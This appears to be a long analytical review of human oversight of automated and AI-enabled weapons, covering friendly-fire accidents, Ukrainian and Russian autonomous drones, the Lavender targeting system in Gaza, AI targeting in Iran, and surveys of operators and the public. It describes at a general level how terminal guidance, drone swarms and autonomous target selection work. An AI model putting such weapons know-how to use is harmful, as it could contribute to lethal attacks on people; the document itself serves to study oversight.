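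The battle watch captain did not order a cease-fire until almost five minutes after someone called "Stop shooting at us" over the radio. In NASA's simulations, remote pilots responded to an urgent warning in about ten seconds, but they had a clear alert and knew what it meant. The officers in the Red Sea first had to accept that their own side was the danger. Both launches came within about a minute, so even a prompt order might have been too late for the second jet.

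### Poor supervision by operators

In each of these cases, investigators could point to a person who made a mistake. That explanation is strongest where the person had a simple way to avoid the mistake. The Nogales pilot had a checklist, and the Tesla driver had repeated alerts. The case of the Gettysburg's captain is less clear, because the evidence that the jets were friendly was spread among people and systems that weren't sharing it properly.

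Individual carelessness is a weaker explanation when several people make the same mistake together. More than one member of the Vincennes crew reported that the airliner was descending, and nobody on the Gettysburg managed to correct the captain. One careless person can't account for these failures, which can come from a shared expectation or a shared display. Replacing the people involved also leaves their successors with the same display.

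### Organisation and doctrine

Kahn and colleagues look for the cause in how a force trains its crews and tells them to use their equipment. They compare the Army's Patriot with the Navy's Aegis because the two systems have much the same semi-automatic and automatic modes, so any difference in how their crews behave is unlikely to come from the machines' capabilities.

Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default, which added to the trust crews had learned in training. In some of the 2003 incidents, the system was only in semi-automatic mode, and a person confirmed the wrong track, so the habit of trusting the system could evidently do harm in either mode. The Navy, by contrast, preferred human decisions and had several qualified sailors work on identifying each aircraft. A 1991 training manual warned them that the identification friend or foe (IFF) system might be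 faulty.

This contrast fits the kind of mistake each crew made. Patriot crews accepted a wrong classification from the machine, while the Vincennes crew acted against the machine's correct data. But the contrast doesn't show which approach is safer. Judging that would require knowing how often each system tracked friendly or civilian aircraft during combat, and how often its crew fired on them. Comparing the number of deaths wouldn't help, because that number depends on whether the aircraft was a fighter or an airliner.

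The Navy's manual also shows how a policy that favours human judgement can fail under pressure. Under it, crews had to send as many aircraft as possible to inspect a contact that gave no correct IFF reply, but if time was short, they had to assume the contact was an enemy. A crew that correctly suspected its equipment was faulty could therefore follow the rule and still shoot down a friendly aircraft.

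Kahn and colleagues published their comparison in November 2024, a month before the Gettysburg opened fire. They described the Navy as biased towards the human, yet investigators found that the ship's crew had relied too much on technology. Either the Navy's approach had changed since the documents that Kahn and colleagues cite, or it had never protected crews as well as their comparison suggests. Organisation still explains much of what happened that night, including the missing handover about the IFF and the lack of practice with the carrier.

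### Software designed without its users

Ding argues that two older theories of accidents give too little weight to how armed forces buy and develop software. Normal accident theory holds that accidents are unavoidable in complex, tightly coupled systems, where a small fault can spread faster than anyone can understand it. The theory of high reliability organisations holds that experienced staff, respect for expertise and a habit of learning from failure can prevent accidents. Ding says both theories focus on what happens after the software enters service, when designers have already made most of the decisions that affect safety.

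American military software has typically followed a "waterfall" process, in which officials write the requirements, a contractor designs and builds the software, and operators try it near the end. Ding describes three ways this makes accidents more likely. Designers produce confusing displays because they don't know how people will use them. They also miss dangers that an experienced operator might have foreseen. And by the time operators find a fault in testing, changing the design is too expensive.

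His clearest example is a Patriot failure in the 1991 Gulf War. An Iraqi missile hit a barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. The Army's investigators blamed a timing error that made Patriot's tracking less precise the longer the computer ran without a restart. Specialists knew about the error and had written a correction, but didn't give it priority because they doubted that crews would leave the system running that long. Nobody at the console could have seen the problem and overruled the machine. Better communication between the specialists and the crews might have revealed how urgent the correction was.

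The case for blaming the design of Aegis is less direct. Jaffe recalls that RCA sent its requirements to the Navy and got one meeting of a few hours in response. He is a credible witness, since he had served on ships with earlier versions of the system, but he was describing an argument he had lost decades before. Whether the display he wanted would have saved the airliner depends on the unresolved question of the track number.

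Many ships carried Aegis and many crews used Patriot, all with software developed through the same kind of process, and most of them never shot down an airliner or a friendly jet. A flaw they all shared can explain why all of them were at greater risk, but not why one crew failed on a particular day. Ding includes one contrasting case, the software that the US Air Force used in the 2021 airlift from Kabul, which its developers had improved in repeated cycles. He thinks it shows that such development can reduce risks. But running an airlift is a different task from identifying aircraft while under attack, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the development process.

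Later evidence from the Gettysburg shoot-down gives Ding's argument some support. A Navy officer told reporters that the IFF software problem affected other ships "across the board", and another said the Navy had spent more than $55 million since the shoot-down to fix Aegis faults. The official summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), mentions none of this. It attributes the shoot-down to too little joint training, a lack of "forceful backup" (crew members speaking up to correct a superior) and poor cohesion in the group.

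Ding noticed the same pattern in the 153-page official report on the Vincennes, which mentions the captain more than 70 times but never mentions RCA. He suggests that the officers who staff such inquiries want to avoid implicating senior procurement officials. They may also know more about running a ship than about designing software. For either reason, an official report that doesn't discuss design is poor evidence that the design was sound.

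| Explanation | Facts it explains best | Facts it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Poor supervision by operators | The Nogales pilot skipped a checklist, and the Tesla driver ignored repeated alerts | Why several people on the Vincennes made the same mistake |
| Organisation and doctrine | Patriot crews accepted wrong classifications, and the Gettysburg's new watch didn't know the IFF was faulty | Why a Navy crew relied too much on its equipment in 2024 |
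| Software acquisition | Aegis didn't show whether an aircraft was climbing, and Patriot's timing error remained uncorrected at Dhahran | Why most crews with the same software had no such accident |

The explanations can all be true of one accident. On the Gettysburg, a working IFF would probably have shown the jets as friendly. A proper handover would have given the new watch a reason to doubt their screens, and a captain who had asked where the returning jets were might have held fire. Any one of these could have been enough to prevent the accident. An inquiry's choice of main cause depends partly on what its members think people could reasonably have changed. For a navy deciding what to fix, correcting the software has the advantage of helping every ship, including those whose captains are tired or poorly informed.

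### Hindsight and the accidents that didn't happen

People sometimes settle on an explanation before the facts are known. In March 2026, three American F-15Es were lost over Kuwait. US Central Command, in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), attributed the loss to Kuwaiti air defences while it investigated the cause. No official finding shows whether automation played any part. Within days, New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) treated the loss as a warning about AI and named a Patriot missile as the most likely cause, though it also mentioned a report in which unnamed sources blamed a Kuwaiti fighter jet. Ryan's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* also points to a Kuwaiti jet, but officials had not confirmed that account.

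Even careful investigators judge a decision already knowing its outcome. The Gettysburg inquiry judged the captain's decision against all the information available to him. In hindsight, the signs that the jets were friendly are easy to pick out. During the attack, they came in among reports of real drones and missiles, and some of the equipment that should have confirmed them was broken. The captain may still have been at fault, but the inquiry's list of missed signs makes his task look easier than it was.

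Records made before an accident are a partial remedy for hindsight bias. The General Accounting Office, which audited federal programmes for Congress, published a critical report on the testing of Aegis three weeks after the Vincennes shot down the airliner. Its staff had finished their interviews about three months before the shoot-down, so the outcome couldn't have influenced what people told them. The auditors found that crews in tests could work out the direction, timing and type of the simulated threats in advance. This is strong evidence that the Navy didn't know how crews would cope with a surprise. But the auditors also examined five other weapon systems, and people who search old reports after a disaster can find a warning that seems to fit while rarely counting the warnings that no disaster followed.

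Accident reports also leave out supervisors' successes. In an invented example, one force's software labels ten friendly aircraft as hostile and its crews shoot down two of them, while another's mislabels 1,000 and its crews also shoot down two. The first force's crews prevented 80 percent of possible shoot-downs and the second's prevented 99.8 percent. Each force would have two accidents to investigate, and the reports could describe identical mistakes. Without a count of the times its crews held fire, the reports would not show that the second force has much worse software and much better supervisors.

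Those occasions leave few traces, because a sailor who notices that a track is climbing and says so may prevent a disaster that nobody else knew was close. More than 30 American warships took part in the fighting around the Red Sea, and the IFF problem was not confined to the Gettysburg. Other crews may have seen friendly jets as unknown contacts and waited, or they may have been lucky. The Gettysburg's crew targeted a third F/A-18 that night but did not fire at it. Air Force Times, which reports this, doesn't say who or what stopped the shot.

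## Reporting from current wars

Journalists covering the wars in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran mostly depend on what people choose to tell them, whereas the investigators of the Gettysburg shoot-down could question the crew and study the ship's records. It therefore matters who is speaking. Officials know how a whole force is supposed to work but have a policy to defend, and manufacturers know their machines well but want to sell them. A named soldier risks his reputation on what he says, though he may know only his own unit. An unnamed soldier can speak more freely, but readers can't tell what he was in a position to see.

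### Terminal guidance

Jamming can cut the link between a drone and its operator before the drone reaches its target. With terminal guidance, software flies the last stretch of the attack, so the drone can continue without the link.

The operator flies the drone by its video feed until she finds a target. She marks it on her screen, and the software locks on, meaning it follows the target from one video frame to the next. As the drone nears the target, the link fails because the enemy jams it or a hill blocks the signal. The software then steers the drone into whatever it has locked on to.

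Suppose, using invented numbers, that a drone flying at 20 metres per second locks on to a target 600 metres away, so it will hit in 30 seconds. If the link holds until the drone is 400 metres from the target, the operator has ten seconds to change her mind, and nobody can intervene in the last 20. If the link fails at lock-on, she has no time. She can't know when it will fail, so she should treat lock-on as her last chance to change her mind.

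The operator is therefore in the loop when she chooses the target, but may be out of it for the rest of the attack. Her judgement stays sound only if the scene doesn't change before impact and the software keeps following the right object. If the software switches from a military truck to the car beside it, nobody can correct the error.

Danylo Polozhukhno, a major in a Ukrainian drone regiment, says in Channel 24's *Автономний український дрон таємно знищував російських солдатів*, a Ukrainian news report, that his soldiers' drones can lock on to targets, track them and steer themselves over the last metres. He says his unit doesn't use drones that choose and hit targets without an operator. He speaks only for his own regiment, and he would have a reason to deny breaking Ukraine's rules, which require a person to make the final decision to strike. But his account broadly matches Meduza's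 *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, which reports that both armies have so far used machine vision on a large scale only to lock on to targets that an operator has already chosen.

Losses among drone operators also give Ukraine a strong reason to automate more. According to *Human vs. Machine*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, one Ukrainian brigade reported losing up to 70 percent of its drone operators in one week. Mykhailo Fedorov, as defence minister, wanted operators to control drones from anywhere in the country, with full autonomy as the eventual goal. Remote control is a separate step from autonomy, because it can move operators out of danger while keeping them in the loop. The same article reports that armed Ukrainian ground robots held front-line positions for 45 days in late 2025 while operators controlled them from safe locations.

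### Interceptors

Ukraine also uses drones to shoot down other drones, such as the Shaheds that Russia launches at Ukrainian cities. Fedorov announced that a new technology automates 95 percent of an interception, from launch to the destruction of the Shahed. Censor.NET's *Ukrainian interceptor drones are already autonomously shooting down Shaheds* quotes him as saying that the operator watches the targets move, selects one and gives the command to strike, and that the software guides the interceptor, recognizes the Shahed and locks on.

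This is an official's claim about a successful project, and the 95 percent is the share of the process that software carries out. By Fedorov's account, the operator still decides what to attack, so the arrangement is management by consent, despite the word "autonomously" in the headline.

The Cipher Brief describes Octopus, another Ukrainian interceptor, as designed to destroy incoming drones without a person approving each shot, but Channel 24 says that Ukrainian rules require a person to confirm the attack even when the target is a Shahed. Octopus may have an exemption, or it may be able to attack without approval but not be allowed to. The Cipher Brief argues for allowing attacks without approval because, in a mass attack, waiting for approvals could lead to more deaths than it prevents. That argument is stronger for interceptors than for attack drones because a Shahed carries nobody,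 but it still depends on the software not mistaking a friendly aircraft for a Shahed.

### Swarms in combat

In a swarm, the drones communicate with one another and divide the work. SAN's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drone swarms against Russian forces*, which draws on a Wall Street Journal report, describes missions that use software from the Ukrainian company Swarmer. A reconnaissance drone maps a route to the target, and the bomb-carrying drones decide among themselves which will strike and when.

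The figures for combat use come from one Ukrainian officer, whom SAN doesn't name. He said his unit had used the system more than a hundred times in a year. Most missions used three drones, some units had flown as many as eight, and tests had reached 25. SAN reports that Swarmer's systems have flown more than 10,000 test missions in the field, but doesn't say how many involved a swarm. Early on, the drones sent one another so much information that they overloaded their network.

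These swarms are far smaller than the one at Fort Campbell, where a single commander had more than 80 real robots, but they carry real bombs. "You set the target and the drones do the rest," said Serhii Kupriienko, Swarmer's chief executive. The company says that a person must authorize any attack. It is unclear whether one approval covers a single bomb or the whole mission. The difference could matter a great deal if a second drone arrives a few minutes after the first has struck, because medics may have reached the position by then, and a person who gave approval before the first strike would have decided without knowing about them.

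Russia may be working on drone swarms that attack without human approval. Tom's Hardware's *Russian freelancers use Claude to program autonomous combat drone swarm* describes software meant to choose targets and detonate without a person in the loop. Writing such software is much easier than making it work in combat, so the report is evidence of intent but not of combat use.

### The test near Bakhmut

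In June 2026, Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy told New Scientist that drones with no link to a person had already killed Russian soldiers, in a test about two years earlier near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar in eastern Ukraine. According to dev.ua's *In Ukraine, fully autonomous Terminator drones destroyed Russians*, ten quadcopters were to fly three to five kilometres in about ten minutes and then switch to "Terminator mode", in which an AI model searched for targets by itself. Piloted drones later inspected the area and found "a couple of soldiers, one truck", according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026).

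If this is accurate, the last human judgement came about ten minutes before the search began. Whoever chose the area could not have known who would be in it by then. Kokhanovskyy said the drones would kill everything they saw, so he was not claiming that they could tell a soldier from a civilian.

His interview is still one manufacturer's claim, although Tom's Hardware calls it the most compelling evidence yet of such killings. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that Kyiv has not confirmed the claim. Channel 24 says that nobody has released video of the attack or any other direct proof. Chasiv Yar was heavily contested, so other weapons could have killed the people found dead there afterwards. The inspection did not establish what most of the ten drones hit, if anything.

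Kokhanovskyy also has a stake in the subject. Small Wars Journal reports that he wants Ukraine to change its rule against fully autonomous targeting, and that he is building a battery of 64 interceptors that need a person only for the last step. But he was admitting to something his own government's rules now forbid, at an event hosted by a Ukrainian embassy, so he is less likely to have invented the whole account. A test probably took place, but it is much less certain that the drones killed anyone.

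People also disagree about why the test was not repeated. Channel 24 attributes this to the rules. An academic cited by Tom's Hardware concluded that the test must have shown that drones are more effective with people in the loop. Two soldiers and a truck would be a modest result for ten drones, but nobody has said what ten piloted drones would have achieved in the same place.

If Fedorov is right, Ukraine has since resumed such tests. According to Meduza, he said after leaving office that Ukrainian forces were using Russian-annexed Crimea to test AI systems that select targets independently. This is hard to reconcile with the government's official position, unless the rule exempts tests. Tests over occupied territory can still kill people, although nobody has reported deaths from these.

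### The deaths in Zaporizhzhia

More physical evidence exists about a Russian drone that exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) names the three people the drone killed: Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48.

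Ukrainian officers and drone specialists think the operators sent the drone to that petrol station and left it to choose its exact target when it arrived. The software had apparently learned to recognize propane tanks, but the drone hit a neighbouring building instead.

The specialists' case rests on several findings, some stronger than others:

| Finding | What it supports | What it leaves open |
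|---|---|---|
| The drones had no antennas and sent no radio signals | Nobody was steering them | They could have followed a route programmed before launch |
| Similar drones carried an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer that can process video | They could recognize objects in flight | The computer could have been there only to navigate |
| The computer held images of the terrain | The drone could find its way by landmarks | Whether it also chose targets |
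| The computer's code listed kinds of objects to attack | The drone chose its own final target | Outsiders have only the Ukrainian specialists' description of the code |

The code is the most important of these. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out that missing antennas alone would not prove autonomous targeting. Nvidia confirmed that the computer in the photographs was its product, but this does not show what the computer was doing.

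The New York Times reporters saw the wreckage of two other drones, which had failed to explode. Meduza notes that their article doesn't show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three civilians. That drone flew in a group of about six, none of which sent radio signals, so it was probably the same kind as the other two.

News reports differ on how firmly Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, endorses this account. The Insider reports that she called the attack the first documented case of its kind, while Rzeczpospolita reports her saying it would be the first if the findings are confirmed. The more cautious version fits the evidence better, since the people who examined the drone belong to one side of the war.

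It is also unclear how far the drone's autonomy caused these deaths. People chose to attack a petrol station in a city, and a piloted drone might have killed the same three civilians or more. The building would have been in a pilot's way too, although a pilot might have flown around it. But without a link to the drone, an operator had no chance to see people nearby and turn it aside. The operators chose "a target category, not a victim", as Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) writes in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*.

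Such attacks may have become routine. In October, Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's president, said that dozens of Molniya drones able to find targets by themselves appeared in the Zaporizhzhia sector every day, according to UA.News' *Russia is using drones capable of autonomously locating targets*. Beskrestnov has technical expertise, but it is hard to tell from the ground whether a silent drone is choosing a target or following a route, so his figure may include both.

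### Lavender

In Gaza, software was used at an earlier stage, to help produce a list of people to kill. Israeli officers then decided whether to approve each strike. The Israeli publication +972 Magazine, which broke the story with its sister site Local Call in April 2024, says that Israel was not relying on fully autonomous weapons. An officer who reviews such a list has much the same task as a drone operator under management by consent.

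UPI (2024) cites a Guardian report that the system, called Lavender, had identified 37,000 alleged Hamas targets. Fortune (2024) says that before the war, the army allowed such assassinations only after thoroughly assessing a target and finding that he was a senior Hamas operative.

The information about the review comes from unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. According to the central passage of the +972 article, quoted in Longreads (2024), officers had sweeping approval early in the war to adopt Lavender's lists and didn't have to check thoroughly why it had selected someone or look at the raw intelligence. One source said that people often served only as a "rubber stamp" and normally spent about "20 seconds" on each target before authorizing a bombing, just to make sure that the person was male.

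The 20-second figure therefore comes from one unnamed person's estimate. Another +972 article attributes it to "intelligence officers". Others may have confirmed the figure, or the plural may just be loose wording.

According to Ynetnews, the sources also said that the intelligence unit had checked a random sample of Lavender's results and found it 90 percent accurate. If that means one person in ten on the list didn't belong there, a list of 37,000 would contain about 3,700 such people. The reported check, that a target was male, would catch women listed by mistake but not men. Even an hour spent on it would have been inadequate, because the officers would still have lacked the knowledge that real oversight requires. More time would have helped only if they had used it to look at the intelligence.

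The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejects this account. It told the Guardian that it uses no AI system that "identifies terrorist operatives" or predicts whether someone is one. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) quotes the IDF describing Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence. The IDF also said that analysts are under orders to examine each target independently and verify that a strike would be lawful, according to the Washington Times (2024). An army spokesman, Nadav Shoshani, also defended the use of Lavender, UPI reports.

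The dispute is partly about wording, since a database that combines several sources and ranks people by how suspicious they look could fit both descriptions. The two sides disagree more seriously about how officers checked targets. Neither an order to examine every target nor one officer's habits shows what officers generally did. Time-stamped records of the approvals would do much to settle the question.

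### Who was in a hurry

*Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) distinguishes between inherent and induced shortages of time for human review. A shortage is inherent when the threat imposes it. For example, a nuclear missile usually arrives less than 30 minutes after launch, and commanders cannot extend that time. A shortage is induced when commanders create it by expecting people to keep up with the machine.

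They put Gaza in the induced category. Unnamed sources told +972 that automation had raised target production from 50 a year to 100 a day, which is 730 times the earlier rate. One source compared the work to a factory and said that superiors judged officers by how many targets they produced. If that is true, an officer who stopped to examine a doubtful case would have looked less productive than a colleague who approved it without examining it.

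Some of the hurry in Gaza may have been unavoidable. A man under surveillance can leave a house within minutes, so officers may have to decide quickly when to strike. But whether he belongs to Hamas doesn't change from minute to minute, and officers could have checked that days before.

*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, suggests that such short checks probably result from a mixture of automation bias, pressure to approve targets, and fatigue. Amoroso and colleagues add that an officer who wrongly overrules the software has to answer for the mistake, whereas one who accepts a bad recommendation can blame the software.

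At the error rate reported for Lavender, one in ten, officers who could see the evidence would have had good reason to trust their own doubts. In the earlier example, one recommendation in a hundred was wrong, and only 15 percent of a careful supervisor's rejections were correct. If one in ten is wrong and she judges as well as before, she correctly rejects 90 of 1,000 recommendations and wrongly rejects 45, so two thirds of her rejections are correct.

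### The war with Iran

American forces reportedly used AI to find targets in their 2026 strikes on Iran, but much less is known about how people reviewed those targets. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants Congress to require human involvement in lethal decisions, gives an outline in a report based on press accounts. The group says the military used Claude, a language model from the American company Anthropic, inside the Maven Smart System, a Pentagon platform for analysing intelligence. This reportedly let the military strike more targets than human analysts could have prepared in the same time.

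The report says that the operations produced documented targeting errors, and that it is unclear whether analysts could really assess the system's recommendations and intervene. Some of its evidence is weak. It supports a statement about what "recent reporting" shows with a 2014 article and a 2016 study, which can't describe a war in 2026.

Small Wars Journal's account of the Ukrainian test briefly describes American practice, in which AI may detect, identify or prioritize targets but a person keeps authority over the final decision. This description of policy, by an outside researcher, identifies who is formally in charge but not how long that person spends reviewing a target or how often they reject one. American officials do not appear to have published either figure for the Iran strikes.

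In March 2026, a group of senators wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, asking for answers about civilian casualties in Iran and the bombing of a school. A mistaken strike in a campaign that used AI could have come from an old map or a stray bomb, so it doesn't show that the AI chose the target or that a reviewer missed an error she could have caught. To find out what went wrong, investigators would need to know what the software recommended, what the reviewer saw and how she responded.

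Americans for Responsible Innovation wants the law to give a person at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon attacks, with exceptions for urgent defence. Judging by the takeover experiments, that might be enough time to stop an attack by reflex, but not to review it.

### Minutes per target

The average time available for each target depends on the number of targets, the number of reviewers and the hours they work:

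minutes per target = reviewers × minutes each spends reviewing per day / targets per day

The table assumes that each reviewer spends eight hours a day on nothing else. The left results column uses the 100 targets a day from the Israeli testimony, and the right one uses the reported rate for Avengers, a Ukrainian AI platform that analyses video from drones and cameras. The Cipher Brief says Avengers can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week, or about 1,714 a day.

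| Reviewers | Time per target at 100 a day | Time per target at 1,714 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8 minutes | 17 seconds |
| 5 | 24 minutes | 1.4 minutes |
| 20 | 1 hour 36 minutes | 5.6 minutes |
| 100 | 8 hours | 28 minutes |

These figures are upper limits because they assume reviewers are busy all the time. If reviewers should be busy no more than 70 percent of the time, as the workload studies suggest, a single reviewer with 100 targets has 3.4 minutes for each instead of 4.8. If two people must check every target independently, the time for each check is halved.

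The figure for Avengers also overstates how much people have to review. Some of the 12,000 are probably repeat sightings of the same vehicles, and Ukraine doesn't have the munitions to attack everything its cameras find. Software can sort the whole list, and people can save careful review for the targets the force means to strike. Ukrainian officials describe Avengers similarly, as a filter that doesn't replace human judgement.

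The same arithmetic makes it harder to blame a lack of staff for the 20-second approvals in Gaza. At that speed, one person could approve all 37,000 names in about 26 eight-hour days. At ten minutes per name, a team of 20 would need about 39 days, which is a lot of work but feasible for an army that was bombing for months. Ten minutes may still be too little time to judge whether a person is a fighter. To spend an hour on each name and finish in the same time, the army would need a team of 120 or a shorter list.

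### A quick check or a formality

A short review can still be meaningful. An analyst who has followed a launcher for three days may need only 20 seconds to confirm that it is still there. To distinguish her from a reviewer who approves everything, an army would need records of what reviewers reject, the reasons for their decisions, and which errors are discovered later. No armed force is known to publish such records.

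Rejection rates are the easiest to collect. The Cipher Brief recommends treating approval rates near 100 percent under heavy load as a warning, and auditing how often people overrule the software. But a high approval rate can also mean the software is accurate, so the rate is useful only alongside an estimate of the software's errors. Suppose 100 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong and the reviewers reject five. Even if all five rejections are correct, 95 errors get through.

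Comparing busy days with quiet ones can also show whether reviewers are really checking recommendations. If they reject 8 percent on quiet days and 1 percent on busy ones, with the same software and kinds of targets, they have probably stopped checking properly on busy days because of the workload. Reviewers who are really checking should also take longer over doubtful cases, so one who spends 20 seconds on every case probably isn't.

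Recorded reasons show what the reviewer checked. A reviewer who gave "target is male" as her reason would reveal that she had not examined whether he was a fighter. Repeating the software's label adds no information, but citing a separate source, such as a call from troops nearby, shows that she had something to compare the label with. Writing reasons takes time, and if only rejections require one, reviewers have an incentive to approve.

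Errors found later are the best measure of a review because they show whether it improved the target list. An army could give a random sample of approved targets to experienced analysts who have plenty of time and don't know what the first reviewer decided. If 10 percent of the software's recommendations are wrong and so are 10 percent of the approved targets, the review did not improve the list, however long it took. The careful supervisor in the example above would reduce the error rate to about 1 percent. Ideally the army would make this check before the strikes, because afterwards the evidence may be buried under rubble.

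A drone that flies without a link and destroys itself on impact may leave no operator logs and no video, according to Small Wars Journal. An army could study what its operators entered before launch and test the software on recorded scenes. But unless the drone sends data back or part of its memory survives, nobody can check what its sensors detected when it selected a target.

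## Surveys of drone crews, officers and the public

Accident investigators and war reporters mostly hear from supervisors after something has gone wrong. Survey researchers ask many people the same questions on ordinary days, so they can better describe normal working conditions, such as how tired and bored crews are.

### Tired crews

Large drones can stay in the air longer than a crew can stay alert, so crews work in shifts around the clock. In one US Air Force study, crews reported moderate to high levels of boredom. Working shifts during sustained operations also made them significantly more likely to report symptoms of a sleep disorder. Another military survey found that aircrew were as tired as maintenance workers, and that people on shifts were as tired at their home base as on deployment. The researchers concluded that shift work itself is tiring and that aircrew rest rules may do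 little to prevent this fatigue. If so, moving a control room from a war zone to a home base won't make its crews more alert.

These conditions make long watches harder. Hart's volunteers gave their screens full attention for only about a third of a single four-hour session. Someone on her fifth straight night shift may well do worse, although a real mission also gives her more reason to concentrate.

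A staff shortage adds to the problem. The Air Force's special operations command often had more work than its available crews could cover, and commanders had to waive the normal rest rules. Giving each person more drones could ease the shortage, but only if the command uses the time saved to shorten shifts instead of flying more missions.

The samples in these surveys are small. *Fatigue in pilots of remotely piloted aircraft before and after shift work* (2009), which followed up one group of crews a year after their shift schedule changed, had a sample of 66, according to *Fatigue*, a summary by AviationPros. A study of Reaper drone crews in the special operations command had 72. Samples this small can reveal a widespread problem, and crews are well placed to say how tired they are. But an operator can't report launchers she failed to notice, so her answers don't show how much fatigue affects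 her oversight.

### Which weapons officers say they trust

Trust researchers often have to ask about weapons that nobody has used yet, and the answers depend heavily on how the researchers describe the weapon. Lushenko (2026) varied the description on purpose in *AI, trust, and the war room*. In October 2023, he asked senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges to imagine the Army adopting a new AI-enabled technology in a large war against an equally strong enemy. Each officer rated nine versions of the technology from 1 ("strong distrust") to 5 ("strong trust").

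This was a conjoint survey, in which a computer chooses the features of each imagined system at random. One system might collect intelligence with maximum precision and some human control, while the next carries out strikes with moderate precision and no human control. If an officer trusts the first more, those two ratings can't show which feature made the difference. But over hundreds of ratings, the systems with maximum precision and those with moderate precision have about the same mix of other features, so the difference between their average ratings shows the effect of precision.

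Lushenko varied nine features and converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. The table shows five of the features. Figures marked "about" combine an average he reports with his estimate of the feature's effect.

| Feature | Lower average trust | Higher average trust |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Moderate: 0.59 | Maximum: 0.70 |
| Human control | Fully autonomous: 0.59 | Control shared with a person: 0.68 |
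| Purpose | Strikes: about 0.61 | Collecting intelligence: 0.68 |
| Regulation | None: about 0.58 | International: 0.67 |
| Civilian casualties | Highest number: 0.47 | Lowest number: about 0.78 |

Human control raised trust by 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about a third of a point on the original five-point scale. Even fully autonomous systems averaged above the midpoint of 0.5, but that average includes uses such as relaying messages. Officers trusted full autonomy less when the system carried out strikes. One officer wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is."

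Civilian casualties affected the officers' ratings more than three times as much as human control did. But the officers read how many civilians the system would kill before they rated it, whereas an operator in combat has to decide without knowing the outcome. The ratings therefore partly measure approval of a known result, which is not trust as Lee and See define it, because trust in their sense requires uncertainty.

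The officers read about a technology that an army uses in war, so a battlefield reading of the results fits the question better than a strategic one. Lushenko presents the results as evidence about AI in strategic decisions, such as whether to escalate a crisis, but Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify*, his own summary of the survey, describes it as a study of trust on the battlefield.

According to the summary, nearly a hundred officers gave usable answers. They were a convenience sample, chosen because Lushenko could reach them, so they don't represent the US military as a whole. He later gave the survey to nearly 500 officer cadets at American universities. The cadets trusted the systems more than the senior officers did and were more willing to accept less accurate ones, especially if these contributed most to the mission. That is worrying because under pressure almost any weapon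 can seem essential to the mission.

Officers elsewhere also want some human involvement. Students on Finland's general staff course, surveyed in 2023 and 2025, strongly supported using AI for demanding military tasks as long as a person stayed on the loop. This condition is weaker than requiring a person to approve each action.

### What the public finds appropriate

The public also prefers weapons that keep a person involved. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a January 2026 online survey of 1,000 people in each of nine countries: China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents rated how appropriate they found six military uses of AI on a seven-point scale. In every country, they gave the lowest rating to a defence system that "automatically detects and destroys enemy units on the battlefield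 without human intervention".

Although support for this system was low, its average fell below 4, the middle of the scale, only in the United Kingdom, where it was 3.89. The wording may have raised support, since it describes a defensive system that destroys enemies and doesn't mention mistakes or civilians. Jungherr and colleagues expect an offensive weapon would have met more opposition.

The survey can't show whether people would accept nominal oversight. Respondents gave more support to AI that suggests attack options during combat, which the researchers classify as keeping a human in the loop, than to the fully autonomous system. But they weren't told whether that human would have an hour or 20 seconds to consider each suggestion, and someone who approves of the system with an hour's review might strongly object to it with 20 seconds.

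People who saw more risks in AI were slightly more supportive of its military uses, which surprised Jungherr and colleagues. They suggest that these people may think their country needs a dangerous technology because its rivals will have it. Alternatively, some respondents may choose high numbers whatever the question. That would also help explain why support rose with confidence in international rules, when the researchers had expected it to fall.

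### Nine countries and a second opinion

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested how people respond when a machine contradicts them, which opinions about imagined weapons don't show. The participants were 9,016 adults in Australia, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States. The samples represented each country's adults, except in China and Russia, where they covered only city dwellers.

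Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy, using features such as its wing and tail shape. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds in which they had 7 or 10 seconds and part of the aircraft was hidden. In most rounds, they then got advice from a human analyst or an AI algorithm and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser either as having "undergone extensive testing and training" or as still being tested, and decided at random whether its advice was right.

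People changed their answers in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. Assuming the adviser disagreed about half the time and hardly anyone switched after it agreed, people switched in a little under half of the disagreements. In Holbrook and colleagues' experiment, people switched in 58 to 67 percent of their disagreements with a robot.

Horowitz and Kahn also scored each person's background in AI, combining how much they had heard about it, their experience with programming and AI applications, and their answers to two quiz questions. People with the lowest scores switched after AI advice about 20 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for those with middling scores and 16 percent for those with the highest.

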